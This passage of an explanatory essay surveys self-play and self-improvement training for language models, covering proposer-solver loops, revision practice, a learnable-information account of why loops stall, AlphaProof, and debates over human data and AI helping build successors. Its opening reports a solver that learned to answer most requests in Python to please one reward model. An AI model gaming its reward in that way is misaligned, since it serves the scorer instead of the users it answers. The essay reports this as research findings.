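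Some runs eventually degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that made sense. So Kuba and colleagues added a second reward, in which the starting model scored the quality of each exchange on a seven-point scale. They say training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely", but this refers to stability rather than continued improvement.

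The improvement was modest. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the model trained by self-play beat the starting model 40.6% of the time, compared with 40.9% for ordinary GRPO on an existing set of instructions. An unchanged model would score about 33%, since ties also count. Applying self-play after GRPO raised the figure from 40.9% to 43.1%. Most of this gain came from conversational questions, and the model got worse at the kind of requests chatbot users typically make.

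### Practising on earlier attempts

A model can also get new tasks from its own earlier attempts. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) started with ordinary problems, saved the model's attempts, and turned each one into a new task of improving it. An improved attempt could become the start of another task. As in Go-Explore, the model could continue from a promising point without reaching it again.

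Training on whole chains of revisions would take a lot of compute, so each training task was to improve an answer once. The reward was the improvement as a fraction of the largest one possible, or zero if the answer got worse. The system chose starting points where the rewards in a GRPO group had varied most. It sometimes prompted the model for a substantially different solution, and it gave more weight to unusual attempts.

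During training, starting points had been revised fewer than two times on average. In testing, the model could revise its answers up to 16 times in mathematics and machine learning and up to four times in tool use. The table gives the final scores, with the change from the first answer in brackets. Each column uses a different starting model, and all three had already been trained further after pretraining.

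| Training | Mathematics | Tool use | Machine-learning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 (−0.4) | 60.5 (+0.1) | 4.2 (+2.4) |
| GRPO | 18.7 (+1.1) | 73.5 (−0.5) | 48.0 (+9.1) |
| Full method | 20.4 (+2.0) | 76.4 (+1.2) | 58.6 (+8.4) |

After 16 revisions, the model was still fixing more errors than it introduced on most of the mathematics tests, so practising single steps prepared it for longer chains than it had usually seen. But much of the new method's advantage over GRPO came from better first answers. On the machine-learning tasks, where the advantage was largest, the new method gained slightly less from revising than GRPO did.

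The starting problems came from people, so this method extends human data instead of replacing it. Variety among those problems also mattered. A seven-billion-parameter model couldn't learn one of the machine-learning tasks by training on it alone, but could when it trained on that task alongside two others.

### What keeps a loop going

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to explain why these loops so often stall in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They say that R-Zero and a later system that uses web search peaked early and then declined, and that the proposer in *Absolute Zero* tends to write trivial programs. They propose that a loop keeps improving a model only while each round's data contain more structure that the model can learn.

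To make this precise, they borrow a measure from information theory. Let $X$ be the data from one round. Among all the models $P$ that fit within a limit $C$ on size and a limit $T$ on computation, find the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the shortest description of the model, and the other term is the model's loss on the data. For the best such model, $|P|$ measures the learnable information, and the loss measures what still looks random.

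A thousand copies of one easy sum, or a thousand coin tosses, contain almost no learnable information. A thousand exercises that all depend on an unfamiliar rule contain more, because a model that learns the rule can predict the answers. The amount also depends on the model. Text in a simple cipher is effectively random to a model too small to work out the cipher, but a model that can work it out will find structure in the text.

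This also shows how a model can learn from data it wrote itself. A closed loop adds no new facts about the world, but computation can make existing information usable. For example, multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. A model that can only multiply can therefore set factoring problems with correct answers, and a solver that practises on them may learn methods the model didn't have before.

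Liu and colleagues conclude that all three roles have to keep developing:

- The proposer must keep up with the solver and find new kinds of task, not just harder versions of old ones. One way is to have the improved solver write a good program and then turn it into a question.
- The solver needs more capacity as the data get richer, either more weights or more time to reason.
- The verifier must improve with the solver, or it will eventually be unable to judge the solver's work. The remedy they find most promising rewards reasoning that makes a known correct answer more likely, so it needs reference answers from somewhere.

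They also want the proposer to look for outside information that addresses the solver's weaknesses. *Dr. Zero* (2026), the web-search system, partly does this by basing its questions on search results, but it still peaked early, which suggests that access to new information isn't enough on its own.

The experiments support Liu and colleagues' explanation of the problem better than their proposed solution. They estimated the learnable information in data from how much a model's loss on each token fell between first seeing the token and finishing training. Data from stronger proposers contained more learnable information. When they repeated the training described in *Absolute Zero*, the amount of learnable information fluctuated wildly instead of growing, while the solver got worse and the proposer's questions became repetitive.

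But nobody has built a system that meets all the conditions and shown that it keeps improving. The measure is new, and the paper acknowledges that learnable information isn't always useful. The amount of learnable information that solvers extracted also rose with their size only up to a point and then fell, apparently because the larger ones memorised the data. A larger solver could therefore extract less unless the tasks improve too.

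### How far language is from Go

Liu and colleagues also point out, in slides for the paper, that most of these systems aren't really self-play. The proposer and solver don't compete in a zero-sum game, and the arrangement is closer to a curriculum that the model writes for itself. Language also lacks most of the other conditions that AlphaZero relied on:

| Condition | Go | Mathematics with a proof checker | Code with tests | Open-ended language |
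|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | yes | yes | for the programming language, but not for what the user wants | no |
| Free simulation | yes | yes | usually, unless the program affects the outside world | no, since people respond only in real time |
| Unambiguous result | win or loss | valid or invalid proof | pass or fail, but tests can miss errors | no, judges disagree |
| Opponent of equal strength | a copy of itself | none, so something must supply suitable problems | none, as in mathematics | none, and difficulty is hard to measure |
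| Search that improves on the policy | tree search | search over proof steps | run the program, read the error, revise | only as good as the judge |

Mathematics with a proof checker comes closest. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. DeepMind's researchers used a language model to translate a large collection of human-written problems into Lean. AlphaProof then used a method like AlphaZero's to search for a proof or disproof of each statement, and learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. Even a faulty translation was often useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.

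At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to silver-medal level. People had translated the problems by hand, and some proofs took up to three days. AlphaProof also created its own tasks during the contest. It generated variations of a problem and trained on them until it found a complete proof.

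Code comes next, because a program that passes its tests may still fail on inputs that nobody tested. A model that writes its own tests can also misunderstand the problem the same way in both the program and the tests. *Absolute Zero* avoids this by limiting its tasks to what a given program does, a narrower question than whether the program is any good.

### Is human data only a temporary start?

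In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems will soon learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. They think developers have nearly exhausted the most useful human data, and that a system can't discover what people don't yet know by imitating them. Rewards would come from measurable results, such as exam scores, health or energy use, instead of from human opinions of an answer. They also warn that a system that reasons like people will inherit people's mistakes, just as one trained on the ideas of an earlier century would have inherited that century's errors in physics.

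Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, sees a repeated pattern in which imitation gets reinforcement learning working and then becomes unnecessary. His examples are the moves from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, from Minecraft agents trained on videos to DreamerV3, and from theorem provers trained on human proofs to AlphaProof. Language models have so far reached only the first stage, in which imitation gets reinforcement learning working, and Hoogland thinks people working on AI safety pay too little attention to what might follow.

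Only Go clearly fits among his three examples. DreamerV3 learned without demonstrations, but it had easier controls and a list of milestones written by people. AlphaProof began with a pretrained language model, and according to Silver and Sutton it was exposed to about 100,000 human proofs before generating 100 million of its own. It also trained on problems that people had thought worth solving. One critic of Hoogland's argument therefore considers AlphaProof closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaZero.

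Other critics think open-ended tasks will continue to need a human starting point. There are so many possible texts that a search has to start with good habits of reasoning, and few subjects offer a reward as hard to cheat as the result of a Go game. Many tasks also depend on human conventions, such as what an English word means or what a customer considers a fair contract. A system can't discover these through random play, as it can a strong opening in Go. It could learn them by interacting with people, but those people would then be supplying the data.

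Hoogland's supporters reply that the best plans are often ones no human would think of, so conventional wisdom eventually stops helping. Even if that is true, a model could still need human data at the start. The "zero" in names like *Absolute Zero* refers only to the tasks used after pretraining. All four proposer-solver systems from 2025 began with models pretrained on enormous amounts of human text, and in *Absolute Zero* stronger starting models generally gained more. These systems show that a pretrained model can do without some human-written problems, but not whether it could have done without the pretraining.

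### Models that help build their successors

Language models also contribute to their own improvement less directly, by helping people write the code and run the experiments behind the next model. This loop doesn't require a model to train on its own attempts, and people still set the research goals. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It later reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to ratings made by its own models. These figures don't show whether the loop could sustain itself. Suppose a better model speeds up research by 10%, and the resulting improvements speed it up by another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would approach a limit of 20%. Growth would continue without further outside effort only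 if each improvement led to another at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback is not yet that strong.
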